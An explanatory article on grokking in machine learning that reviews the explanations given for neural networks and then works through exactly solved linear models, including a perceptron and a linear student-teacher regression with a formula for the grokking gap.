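# Grokking outside neural networks: Gaussian processes, linear regression and the complexity account

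## What grokking is and how it was explained before October 2023

Grokking is a pattern in machine learning in which a model starts to perform well on unseen data long after it performs well on its training data. Usually the two improve more or less together. In grokking, a model that fits its training examples perfectly but does badly on everything else improves with more training on the same examples, sometimes after a thousand times as many steps as it took to memorise them. The standard diagnosis for such a model is overfitting, which means that it has memorised the examples and missed the rule behind them, and that more training on them should not help. Researchers first reported grokking in neural networks, and until late in 2023 they explained it mostly by features of neural networks that simpler models lack.

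### The original experiment

The name comes from *Grokking*, an OpenAI paper by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who had presented an earlier version under the same title at an ICLR workshop (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2021). They trained a small network to fill in the blanks of a table for division modulo 97. In this arithmetic the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, and every division by a non-zero number has exactly one answer. That makes 9,312 possible questions. A random half served as training data, and the rest as the validation set, which measures performance on unseen questions. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves contained no information about order, such as 5 coming after 4. The network could learn any structure only from how the symbols occurred together in the equations.

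The network was a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly in under 1,000 steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights. Its accuracy on the validation questions improved very little until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. The validation loss, a measure of the network's error on these unseen questions, rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell.

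The experimenters note in an appendix that they switched off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for this run to show how late the improvement can come. Most of their other runs used weight decay, which was the most effective of the aids they tried and more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most of the alternatives. The best-known picture of grokking therefore comes from a run without weight decay, although most later explanations rely on it.

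The delay also grew steeply as the amount of training data fell. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, the network trained on around 25 to 30 per cent of the examples. In that range, reducing the share by one percentage point raised the median time to 99 per cent validation accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, the training and validation accuracy curves ran close together. The network never generalised on some rules. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised its training examples, even when they made up 95 per cent of the table.

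### The definition and its loose ends

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, define grokking in a way that can apply to any model. For a chosen level of performance, E₁ is the time at which the model reaches that level on the training data, and E₂ is the time at which it reaches the same level on unseen data. The grokking gap is E₂ − E₁, and a model groks when this gap is "non-trivial". Miller and colleagues measure time in epochs, or passes through the training data. An epoch is the same as a step when every update uses the whole training set. In the division experiment, with the level set near 100 per cent, the gap is close to a million steps.

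Authors disagree about what else the word requires. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, describes a steep and delayed rise to "a fixed value", so the rise must be sudden but need not reach perfect accuracy. He adds that papers on grokking share no other clear characteristic. Miller and colleagues accept gradual transitions as well as sharp ones, and final accuracies below 100 per cent. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, use errors instead of accuracies. They compare the last step at which the training error is above a small number ε with the first step at which the error on unseen data falls below some constant c. They require only that the interval between these steps be long and that the error on unseen data eventually become small.

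More models show grokking under a looser definition. Miller and colleagues count a slow improvement that finishes late as grokking, although it looks quite unlike the sudden improvement in the division experiment. Some of the disagreement over how widespread grokking is comes from this difference in definition.

### Regression, weight decay and kernels

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The features can be fixed functions of a raw input. For example, a single number x can give the features 1, x and x². The prediction w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² then traces a curve, but it is still linear in the weights, and training changes only the weights. In a neural network, the hidden layers between input and output compute the features, and training changes the features too.

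Training minimises a loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between predictions and targets. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a cruder measure. Suppose a model answers "yes" when its output is positive, and the target for one "yes" case is 1. If the output rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the squared error falls modestly, from 1.21 to 0.81, but accuracy on that case jumps from 0 to 100 per cent. Accuracy can therefore change suddenly while the loss changes smoothly.

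A model with two weights illustrates the remaining ideas. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the true rule is that the answer is x₁, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1. The model is overparameterised, meaning that it has more weights than training examples, so many solutions fit exactly, in this case any pair with w₁ = 1. The weight w₂ is an unseen direction because changing it doesn't affect predictions on the training data, so the training error can't correct it. But on the new input (1, 1), w₂ affects the prediction as much as w₁ does.

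Gradient descent starts from w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 3 and at each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. w₁ soon approaches 1, but w₂ stays at 3, so the model predicts 4 for the new input (1, 1), where the correct value is 1. Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, where λ sets its strength, and this penalty shrinks w₂ by a constant fraction at every step. With half the squared error as the loss, a learning rate (the factor that scales each step) of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the training prediction comes within 0.1 of its target after 23 steps, while the prediction for (1, 1) takes about 3,300 steps to come within 0.1 of the correct value. With λ ten times smaller, the prediction for (1, 1) takes about 34,000 steps.

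A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, which determines how much a known answer at one affects the prediction at the other. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ, the lengthscale, sets how far apart they must be to count as unrelated. With ℓ = 1, two inputs at distance 1 have similarity 0.61, and two at distance 3 have similarity 0.01. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a kernel method as one that picks a kernel without looking at the data, then predicts with a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs. Such a method can fit complicated data, but it doesn't learn its measure of similarity from them.

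### Weights that start too large

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives the explanation closest to the two-weight example. It concerns the norm of the weights, which is the length of the vector containing all of them. For each norm, they searched for the weights with the lowest training loss, then plotted training and test loss against the norm. The training loss was L-shaped, high for small norms and then flat near zero. The test loss was U-shaped, lowest in an intermediate range they call the Goldilocks zone.

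Grokking follows from the mismatch. A network that starts with too large a norm finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The training loss is flat there, so its gradient no longer moves the weights. If only weight decay still acts on them, the norm shrinks as w₀e^(−λt), where w₀ is the starting norm and t is training time scaled by the learning rate. It reaches the zone's norm w_c after a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/λ. The delay should therefore be inversely proportional to λ, and without weight decay (λ = 0) the network should never generalise.

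Both predictions held in a small test in which one network learned to imitate another from 100 examples. With initial weights at twice their usual size, the time to reach 95 per cent training accuracy did not depend on weight decay, while the time to reach 95 per cent test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. With initial weights at half their usual size, the network generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. The same inverse proportionality held over roughly two orders of magnitude for a transformer trained on modular addition. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking by enlarging the initial weights and reducing the training data in three other tasks, which were recognising handwritten digits, predicting a property of molecules and classifying film reviews, though the late rise was much less sharp for film reviews.

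They could also nearly eliminate grokking. When they started the modular-addition transformer with smaller weights and held the norm constant, training and test accuracy rose together. This is better evidence than the plots because it manipulates the supposed cause, though it changes both the initial weight size and whether the norm can vary. Other observations fit the explanation less well. The molecule network grokked without weight decay, so something unidentified must have had the same effect. Gromov's networks also had no weight decay, and their weight norms began to grow as they started to generalise. Miller and colleagues thought the mechanism was plausible but that requiring a spherical zone was too strict.

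The account needs a vector of weights that starts with too large a norm, and a weak force that shrinks the norm. It does not need a hidden layer, but Liu and colleagues used one to explain why algorithmic tasks grok under ordinary initial weights and digit recognition does not. They argue that on modular arithmetic, a weight norm that suits a poor internal representation of the numbers is too large for a good one, so the outcome depends on whether the network learns a representation.

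### Representations and circuits that form slowly

Several groups made that learning central to their explanations. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied a simplified network for addition. It assigns each number a trainable vector (an embedding), adds the two vectors, and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training data and 5 + 9 is not. If the vectors for 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those for 6 and 8, the decoder receives an input it was trained on and outputs 14. The four vectors then form a parallelogram, and the share of possible parallelograms that had formed predicted the network's accuracy on the whole addition table.

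A decoder flexible enough to memorise can fit the training data before the embeddings are in order, and the delay in generalising is the time the ordering takes. Liu and colleagues modelled this ordering as a simple relaxation process whose slowest component sets the time to generalise. For sums of the numbers 0 to 9, the model implied that at least about 40 per cent of the addition table is needed to determine the arrangement of the embeddings, and that more data beyond this shortens the delay. Results from trained networks agreed qualitatively. Whether the delay appeared depended on the learning rates of the embeddings and decoder and on the decoder's weight decay. Grokking occurred at settings between those that gave prompt generalisation and those that gave permanent memorisation, and changing the settings could eliminate it.

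Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer computes addition modulo 113. The network was trained with weight decay on 30 per cent of the pairs, which it fitted quickly, but it generalised only after around 10,000 epochs. They found that it represents each number as an angle. For a handful of frequencies w, it converts a and b into sines and cosines and combines these using the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. It then scores each candidate answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over those frequencies. Each cosine peaks at the correct c, and the different frequencies cancel one another elsewhere. Deleting the five frequencies that the network relied on reduced it to guessing, while deleting all the others slightly improved its performance.

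A group of weights that carries out an identifiable computation like this is called a circuit. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could measure its growth even when test accuracy did not reflect it. They divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The trigonometric circuit forms gradually while test accuracy is still poor. Weight decay then removes the memorised answers that interfere with the circuit, and test accuracy jumps during this removal. In their setting, a network without regularisation (weight decay or another device against overfitting) did not grok.

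Varma and co-authors (2023) argued that weight decay favours the generalising circuit over the memorising one because it is more efficient. Both circuits produce the right training answers, but the generalising circuit does so with smaller weights, so the penalty favours it once it exists. Grokking is delayed because this circuit forms more slowly. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), experiments later confirmed two predictions of this account: ungrokking, where a network that has grokked loses its ability to generalise when training continues on too little data, and semi-grokking, where accuracy rises late and only partially.

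All these accounts depend on the model having parts where a representation can form, such as trainable embeddings or a hidden layer, and Nanda's and Varma's also depend on weight decay. Their evidence is unusually direct, since in Nanda's case the circuit itself can be identified. But the evidence is specific to the example studied. A trigonometric circuit grows during the plateau in modular addition, which does not establish that a circuit grows during every delay.

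### Unstable optimisers

Thilak and co-authors (2022) looked for the cause in the training procedure. Power and colleagues had used Adam, an adaptive optimiser that divides the update for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so that weights with small gradients still change noticeably. Once a network fits its data, the gradients become tiny, and dividing by such small numbers can make the updates unstable. Adam therefore adds a small constant, ε, to the divisor.

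According to Gromov's summary, Thilak and co-authors argued that grokking under Adam without regularisation requires a "slingshot", a sudden spike in the training loss that precedes the rise in generalisation. They could turn slingshots and grokking on and off together by adjusting Adam's ε parameter. On this view, the instability acts like a regularisation penalty because it moves the weights out of a memorising solution where the training loss alone would have left them.

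This would account for the original run, which used Adam and no weight decay, but Gromov soon provided a counterexample to it as a general explanation. He trained a network with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic, using plain gradient descent with squared error and no regularisation, and it grokked consistently, given enough data and time. Its hidden units again learned periodic functions of the inputs, and he derived explicit formulas for these functions. Adaptive optimisers made the network grok sooner but were not necessary.

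### From lazy to rich training

A wide network can fit its data while each weight barely changes. Its features then stay close to their random initial values, and researchers call the training lazy. Training is rich when the features change to suit the task. The neural tangent kernel makes this distinction precise. It measures the similarity of two inputs by how much a small change of weights that alters the output at one also alters it at the other, and is computed as the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs. In lazy training this kernel stays roughly constant, so the network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel.

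Two papers from late 2023, by Kumar and co-authors and by Lyu and co-authors, explained grokking as a delayed transition from lazy training to feature learning. In the early, lazy regime, the network behaves like a fixed kernel that can fit the training examples but is poorly suited to learning the rule behind them. A weak influence keeps acting after the network has fit the examples and eventually moves it out of the lazy regime. The network then learns features and generalises. Kumar and co-authors showed that this influence need not be an explicit penalty. They also argued that grokking requires enough data to learn the rule, but not so much that the early kernel can find it. Lyu and co-authors used small weight decay and proved that the transition between the two regimes is sharp under idealised conditions.

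Mohamadi and colleagues helped explain why the early kernel should fail on modular addition. The numbers are arbitrary symbols, so relabelling them leaves the task equally hard for the network. A kernel that is fixed before training and also treats all labels alike must therefore perform equally well under every relabelling, and there are too many relabellings for it to do well on them all. For the version of the task in which the model judges whether a triple (a, b, c) is correct, they proved that such a method needs a constant fraction of all p³ triples, where p is the modulus, to get its average error below half that of always answering zero. A network that fits the data with suitably small weights needs only a little more than p² triples. In their experiments, the tangent kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed drastically.

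The theorems have gaps. Xu and colleagues point out that Lyu's result guarantees convergence only to a point that satisfies certain necessary conditions for an optimum, which does not by itself imply grokking, and that Mohamadi and colleagues did not prove that gradient descent finds the small-weight solution. The impossibility result also, by its own definition, does not cover methods that choose their kernel using the training data. The account needs a model whose features stay fixed for a while and then change.

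### Networks that fail to grok without regularisation

In settings like Nanda's, grokking disappears without weight decay, which seemed to favour every explanation that rests on weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, later found that it disappears because of the way computers add numbers instead.

A classifying network gives each candidate answer a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. Once every training answer is right, scaling up all the scores by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any answer. For many networks, scaling up the weights does the same. Prieto and colleagues found that after the network fits the training data perfectly, its updates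 align strongly with this scaling direction, which they call naïve loss minimisation. In the output layers, the cosine similarity reached 0.9. The scores therefore keep growing. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the right answer's score leads the others by roughly 16, their exponentials are too small to change the sum, so the computed loss and the gradient for the correct answer are exactly zero. Learning then stops, which Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse.

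They tested this on addition modulo 113, training on 40 per cent of the pairs without weight decay. In this setting, a network with two hidden layers stays at chance on unseen pairs. With more data, test accuracy began to climb but stopped when the collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. When they replaced the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive scores, the network grokked with 40 per cent of the pairs, still without regularisation, while its weight norm increased substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that points along the current weights. The networks then generalised without first overfitting, in one case reaching full test accuracy within 400 steps.

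A falling weight norm cannot be necessary for grokking in networks, because here the norm rose. A network's failure to grok without weight decay is also poor evidence that weight decay is the mechanism, since the penalty may have served mainly to keep the scores within the range the computer can handle. With squared error, a network cannot keep lowering the loss by enlarging its scores, because scores that overshoot their target increase the loss. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why Kumar and co-authors, among others, saw grokking without weight decay in shallow networks. Deeper networks did not generalise in the same settings. The theory from Prieto and colleagues covers networks whose outputs scale in a regular way with their weights, at least approximately.

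### What simpler models lack

Each explanation requires a model to have a certain property, and we can check which of these properties simpler models have. Two of the models in the table below appeared in the examples above. The third, a Gaussian process, is a probabilistic relative of the kernel method. It assigns probabilities to whole functions, and training typically adjusts a few settings of the kernel, such as the lengthscale.

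| Explanation | What it needs | Linear regression on fixed features | Gaussian process with adjustable kernel | Kernel method with fixed kernel, solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Weights that start too large and shrink slowly | Can have it | Lacks it: the search runs over kernel settings | Lacks it: no gradual search |
| Representations and circuits | Trainable embeddings or a hidden layer | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it |
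| Slingshots | An adaptive optimiser such as Adam | Lacks it under plain gradient descent | Has it if Adam adjusts the settings | Lacks it |
| Lazy to rich training | Features that stay put and later change | Lacks it: features never change | Has a changing kernel, but no hidden features | Lacks it |

Linear regression is the hardest case for the lazy-to-rich account to explain, because its tangent kernel is the dot product of two fixed lists of features, so it stays lazy throughout training. The two-weight example suggests that the weight-norm account could apply to linear regression almost unchanged. Gaussian processes are harder still to explain. Miller and colleagues concluded that no existing theory could account for grokking in them, so they proposed a more general account in terms of error and complexity. Finding grokking in such models would not refute what Nanda and colleagues saw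 inside their transformer, because a circuit can be the reason for the delay in one kind of model without being necessary for delay in all of them.

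## The first linear cases, 2022 and 2023

*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) was the first paper to report grokking in a linear model. It appeared in October 2022, a year before the papers that usually receive the credit. Žunkovič and Ilievski were looking for the simplest setting in which grokking can occur, and they solved a small linear classifier exactly. In October 2023, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai solved linear regression exactly in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* and derived a formula for the length of the grokking gap. Their model learns no features and needs no weight decay, so most of the explanations that researchers had proposed for neural networks do not apply to it. They also argued that the late jump in accuracy is an artefact of how accuracy is defined.

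### A perceptron with separable classes

A perceptron is a linear model that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. Žunkovič and Ilievski treat it as the last layer of a deep network whose earlier layers have already produced good features. They assume that a flat boundary can separate all possible positive examples from all possible negative ones, not only those in the training set. They train the perceptron on N examples of each class, with targets of 1 and −1, using squared error and gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. They compute the test error over the whole distribution, so it can reach exactly zero at a definite time. They define the grokking time as the interval between reaching zero training error and reaching zero test error.

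In the simplest case, each input is a single number. Positive examples lie to the right of g and negative ones to the left of −g, and both become exponentially rarer with distance from the gap. The classifier labels everything to the right of a boundary b as positive. Without a penalty on the weights, the boundary at training time t is b(t) = x̄ + (b(0) − x̄)e^(−t), where x̄ is the mean of the training inputs. Suppose the boundary starts far to the right and x̄ lies inside the gap. The training error vanishes when b passes m, the leftmost positive training example. The test error vanishes only when b reaches g, because new positive examples can fall between g and m. The delay is therefore ln((m − x̄)/(g − x̄)).

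This delay is usually short. One of Žunkovič and Ilievski's examples has ten training inputs per class, g = 1, x̄ = 0.7, and a boundary that starts at 21, so the test error takes about 4.2 units of time to vanish. The leftmost of ten random positive inputs lies on average 0.1 beyond the gap, which gives a delay of only 0.3 units. To produce a long delay, they moved the positive training inputs five units to the right and the negative ones five units to the left. This raised m to about 6.1 and the delay to about 2.9 units. The 2022 preprint states that the setup groks "by construction". The journal version, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), omits that statement and adds that typical training sets from this distribution would not count as examples of grokking.

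Their second model has D inputs. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls lie at distances c and −c along the first axis. Only the first input carries information about the class. Its weight settles quickly, while the weights on the other inputs shrink at a rate of λ + 1/(D + 2), where λ is the strength of weight decay. When this slow shrinking determines the outcome, and the training set is large, they estimate the delay as at most

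ln(c⁴/(c⁴ − 1)) / (2(λ + 1/(D + 2))).

This resembles *Omnigrok*, where the delay is inversely proportional to λ, except that here the delay stays finite when λ is zero. The useless inputs vary within the training data, so reducing the training error also corrects their weights. Here too, the example with 128 inputs showed a delay with a shifted training set but not with a randomly drawn one.

Žunkovič and Ilievski also calculate a "grokking probability", which they define as the chance that a random training set eventually leads to zero test error, with or without a delay. It therefore does not measure grokking in the sense of delayed generalisation. When the two balls just touch (c = 1), the probability is zero with ordinary weight decay but can exceed 90 per cent with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

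They then studied a richer task, predicting one step of a cellular automaton called rule 30. The automaton is a row of cells with two possible states, and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Their model was a tensor network, which multiplies many small arrays together. It condenses the cells to the left and right of a position into features and classifies these linearly. With the feature part frozen, the model is a perceptron, and some runs had a plateau in test error much shorter than in standard cases of grokking. When they also trained the feature part, the delay became typical. In the smallest network without a penalty, the test error reached zero at time 1.05 on average, 0.60 after the training error did. The effective dimension of the features, a measure of how many directions they spread over, fell sharply on average just before the test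 error reached zero. The clearest grokking in the paper therefore comes from a model that learns features, so explanations based on representations could still account for it.

*Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (Miller, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) credits grokking in linear regression to two papers from 2023, one by Miller, O'Neill and Bui and the other by Levi and colleagues. That is fair for regression as a task, but Žunkovič and Ilievski had analysed essentially the same training process a year earlier. Their perceptron learns targets of 1 and −1 with squared error, which is linear regression followed by taking the sign. They showed that a linear model can generalise late, though only on unusual training sets. Levi and colleagues cite Žunkovič and Ilievski's paper among the works closest to their own and do not claim to be first.

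### A student that learns from a linear teacher

In the model that Levi and colleagues solved, a linear "student" learns to imitate a linear "teacher". The teacher has a fixed vector of weights T, and its output for an input x is the weighted sum T·x. The student has the same form, with weights S. The d components of each input are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The student trains by gradient descent on the mean squared error over the full training set of N such inputs, each paired with the teacher's exact output. The components of T and the initial components of S are drawn at random with variance 1/(2d).

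The results depend mainly on the dimension ratio r = d/N, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. The derivation assumes that d and N are both very large. The version published at ICLR, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), revises the preprint in places but keeps this model and its solution.

Let D = S − T be the difference between student and teacher. The student's error on an input x is D·x, so the training loss is the average of (D·x)² over the N training inputs. This average can be written with a d-by-d matrix Σ, whose entry in row i and column j is the mean of xᵢxⱼ over the training set:

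training loss = DᵀΣD

For new inputs, the mean of xᵢxⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so Σ drops out of the loss on unseen data:

generalisation loss = DᵀD

Both losses are squared lengths of the same vector. The generalisation loss is the ordinary squared length, while the training loss weights each direction by how much the training inputs vary along it.

The gradient of the training loss is 2ΣD. One step with learning rate η therefore changes D to D − 2ηΣD, and after t small steps

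D(t) = exp(−2ηΣt) D(0).

The matrix Σ has d perpendicular eigenvectors and multiplies each by a number ν, its eigenvalue. The component of D along each eigenvector shrinks as e^(−2ηνt), independently of the others. This component's contribution to the generalisation loss shrinks as e^(−4ηνt), and its contribution to the training loss is ν times as large.

When ν is small, the student therefore corrects its error in that direction slowly, and that error adds little to the training loss. The training loss can become tiny while errors remain in the directions that the training inputs barely cover, and those errors count in full on new inputs. Differentiating the generalisation loss also shows that it falls at a rate of 4η times the training loss, so it can only fall slowly once the training loss is small.

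### The length of the gap

How slow the slowest directions are depends on the smallest eigenvalues of Σ. With unlimited data, every eigenvalue would be 1. With a finite training set, chance makes the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. For large d and N, the eigenvalues follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. When r is below 1, they spread over the range from (1 − √r)² to (1 + √r)², with density

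p(ν) = √((ν₊ − ν)(ν − ν₋)) / (2πrν),

where ν₋ and ν₊ are the two ends of the range. As r approaches 1, the lower end approaches zero.

Because D starts in a random direction, Levi and colleagues assume it has equal components along all the eigenvectors. The training loss is then the average of νe^(−4ηνt) over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, and the generalisation loss is the average of e^(−4ηνt). Late in training, only eigenvalues near the lower end of the distribution matter, so both losses decay roughly as exp(−4η(1 − √r)²t), with the generalisation loss larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². In their experiments with 1,000 input dimensions and r = 0.1, 0.9 and 1.5, the measured losses matched the calculated ones without any fitted parameters.

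Levi and colleagues define accuracy for a regression problem using a method from *Omnigrok*, which counts an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. The errors follow a normal distribution whose variance is the loss L, so accuracy is Erf(√(ε/2L)), where Erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. Accuracy reaches 95 per cent when L falls to ε/4, and the grokking gap is the time between the training loss reaching this value and the generalisation loss reaching it.

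The formula for the gap follows almost directly. When the training loss reaches ε/4, the generalisation loss is still 1/(1 − √r)² times higher. It decays at a rate of 4η(1 − √r)², so the extra time it needs is the logarithm of the first quantity divided by the second:

gap ≈ ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

| r | Range of eigenvalues | Late ratio of generalisation loss to training loss | Gap in steps at η = 0.01 |
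|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 2.1 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 to 2.91 | 11.7 | 716 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 to 3.80 | 380 | 56,000 |

At r = 0.99 the formula gives about 10.5 million steps, and the gap grows without limit as r approaches 1. The gap disappears when there is plenty of data, because Σ is then close to the matrix for new inputs and the two losses are almost the same.

The formula is only the leading term for very small ε. Most of the experiments used ε = 0.001, and at r = 0.5 the correction in the paper's appendix reduces the gap from 716 to about 470 steps. At r = 0.9 the correction fails because it requires the logarithm of a negative number. In a numerical solution of the equations for the two losses, training accuracy reaches 95 per cent after about 2,400 steps, and accuracy on unseen data reaches it after about 23,000. The gap is therefore roughly 20,000 steps, not 56,000, but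 still more than eight times as long as training accuracy took to reach 95 per cent.

### More input dimensions than examples

When r is above 1, the student is overparameterised. The N training inputs cannot span all d dimensions, so a fraction 1 − 1/r of the eigenvalues are zero. The component of D along the corresponding unseen directions never changes. The training loss goes to zero, but without weight decay the generalisation loss, which starts at 1, never falls below 1 − 1/r. At r = 1.5 this minimum is one third, and with ε = 0.001 the final accuracy on unseen data is about 4 per cent.

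Weight decay removes only half of the floor. It shrinks the student's random starting weights in the unseen directions to zero, but the teacher's weights there are as large on average as the student's were at the start, and the training data contain no information about them. Levi and colleagues write that the late behaviour above r = 1 is the same as below it, but their own equation for the losses still has a floor there at any λ. Weight decay cannot lead to perfect generalisation with a random teacher. It led to the right answer in the two-weight example because the true value of the unseen weight was zero.

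### Weight decay, starting weights and several outputs

Below r = 1, weight decay can prevent the student from generalising. The student eventually matches the teacher exactly without weight decay, but with it, each component of the student's weights settles at ν/(ν + λ/2) times the teacher's value. At r = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, this is only about a third of the teacher's value in the slowest direction. Neither loss then goes to zero, and for small λ the generalisation loss settles at 1/(1 − r)² times the training loss, which is 100 times at r = 0.9. If the threshold for 95 per cent accuracy falls between these two final losses, the student fits its training data but never generalises with 95 per cent accuracy. With ε = 0.001 and r = 0.9, this happens for λ between roughly 0.002 and 0.02. Levi and colleagues find that weight decay does not affect the gap when the generalisation loss can still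 settle below the threshold.

Large initial weights have a different role here than in *Omnigrok*. Multiplying the student's initial weights by α multiplies both losses by (1 + α²)/2, which is equivalent to a stricter threshold. The delay can increase because the losses have further to fall, but it approaches the value in the formula, which does not depend on α.

With several outputs, an answer counts as correct when the squared error averaged over the outputs is below ε. Because the loss is also averaged over the outputs, adding outputs shrinks the gradient for each weight, which slows training and lengthens the gap. But the experiments also scale the initial weights so that the loss per output starts lower when there are more outputs. With enough outputs, nearly all answers count as correct soon after training starts, and the gap vanishes. In their preprint, Levi and colleagues report the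 longest gap at about 50 outputs for r = 0.9.

According to the preprint, noise in the training answers adds a constant to the generalisation loss. In the ICLR version, Levi and colleagues add the constant to the training loss instead and conclude that the student can still learn the teacher perfectly. They neglect chance correlations between the noise and the inputs, which do not disappear when d and N grow together. By a standard result on least squares, noise of variance σ² leaves the fully trained student with a generalisation loss of about σ²r/(1 − r), or 9σ² at r = 0.9.

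### A gap without a rival solution

For r below 1, only the teacher's weights fit the training data exactly, because there are more examples than weights and the answers contain no noise. The student approaches this solution throughout training, quickly in some directions and slowly in others, rather than first finding a memorising solution and then switching to a simpler one. At 95 per cent training accuracy, its answers on the training inputs are close enough to count as correct but not exact.

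The size of the weights does not explain the gap either. The student's initial weights and the teacher's weights come from the same distribution, so the squared norm of the student's weights is about the same at the start and end of training. It dips in between and then rises slightly during the gap, whereas an explanation based on a slowly shrinking norm requires it to fall.

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues reach a similar verdict on the explanation that *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* gives in terms of error and complexity. They use it to suggest why the late rise becomes less sharp as the gap grows in a neural network, but note that it could not apply to the linear case, which has no regularisation. Miller was the first author of both papers and Levi was a co-author of the second, so the people pointing out this limitation have a stake in both models. The linear case has only one solution,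 so the complexity account cannot be defended by arguing that gradient descent may prefer simple solutions even without an explicit penalty.

### Whether the jump is an artefact

Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy" rather than a transition from memorisation to understanding. They argue that accuracy depends only on the loss, and that the loss does not change abruptly at the threshold ε, which the experimenter chooses. Both losses fall smoothly from the beginning.

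The calculated curves for r = 0.9 and ε = 0.001 support them on this point. After about 2,400 steps, when training accuracy reaches 95 per cent, the generalisation loss has already fallen to about 2 per cent of its initial value. But accuracy on unseen data is only about 17 per cent, because typical errors are still larger than the tolerance. Someone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly think that the student had learned little beyond its training examples.

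Kumar and co-authors independently found the same problem in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). They plotted accuracy for a single run of a student–teacher task using several thresholds, and whether the run appeared to grok depended on the threshold. The run's training and test losses stayed close together throughout. They concluded that researchers should look for grokking in the loss, because under their definition a delay in the loss implies a delay in accuracy, but not the reverse.

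In the linear model, the rise in accuracy looks sudden only when plotted against the logarithm of time. At r = 0.9, accuracy on unseen data climbs from 10 per cent at about step 800 to 90 per cent at about step 20,000, and it starts climbing well before training accuracy is high. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to accuracy in this model and found that the rise became less steep as the gap grew. However, they report values of r from 1.003 to 1.1, where the generalisation loss cannot fall below 1 − 1/r. With their threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, accuracy on unseen data would stay near zero, so their calculation seems to omit this lower limit. The trend is plausible below r = 1, since a longer gap means the loss is decaying more slowly when it crosses the threshold.

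The delay remains when accuracy is ignored, so it is not an artefact in the same sense. At r = 0.9, the generalisation loss takes much longer than the training loss to reach a given small value. As that value shrinks, the gap between the two times approaches a limit that depends on r and η but not on ε. The gap reflects a real difference between the training data and the data the student will meet. The choice of threshold makes the student appear to begin generalising abruptly at the end of this interval.

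Whether such a delay counts as grokking depends on the definition. A gap of 20,000 steps qualifies under the loose definition by Miller, O'Neill and Bui. Xu and colleagues require the error on unseen data to stay above a fixed constant long after the training error has become small, and they use this definition in their later theorem on ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay). The student does not meet this requirement at any fixed r below 1, because its generalisation loss is at most 1/(1 − √r)² times its training loss. When the training loss becomes small enough, the generalisation loss must already be below the constant.

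*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) described grokking as delayed generalisation with a test loss that does not fall steadily. Their 2023 model does not meet this description, because its generalisation loss can only fall, unlike the validation loss in the original division experiment. Levi and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and also that the model lacks the special weight structures others found in networks and is not a general theory of grokking.

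They suggest that parts of the mechanism may carry over to neural networks. Their formulas also predicted the training of networks with one hidden layer, including a non-linear one, but the derivation assumes lazy training. To test networks that do learn features, they repeated Gromov's modular addition task with modulus 48 and varied the share of the table used for training from 50 to 90 per cent. The gap grew roughly as 1/(r − r*)², where r* is a fitted constant, which resembles the growth near r = 1 in the linear model. But r ranged only from about 0.05 to 0.08, and the theory does not predict r*. This is weak evidence that modular addition groks for the same reason, and later experiments with kernel machines are evidence against the view that its jump is an artefact.

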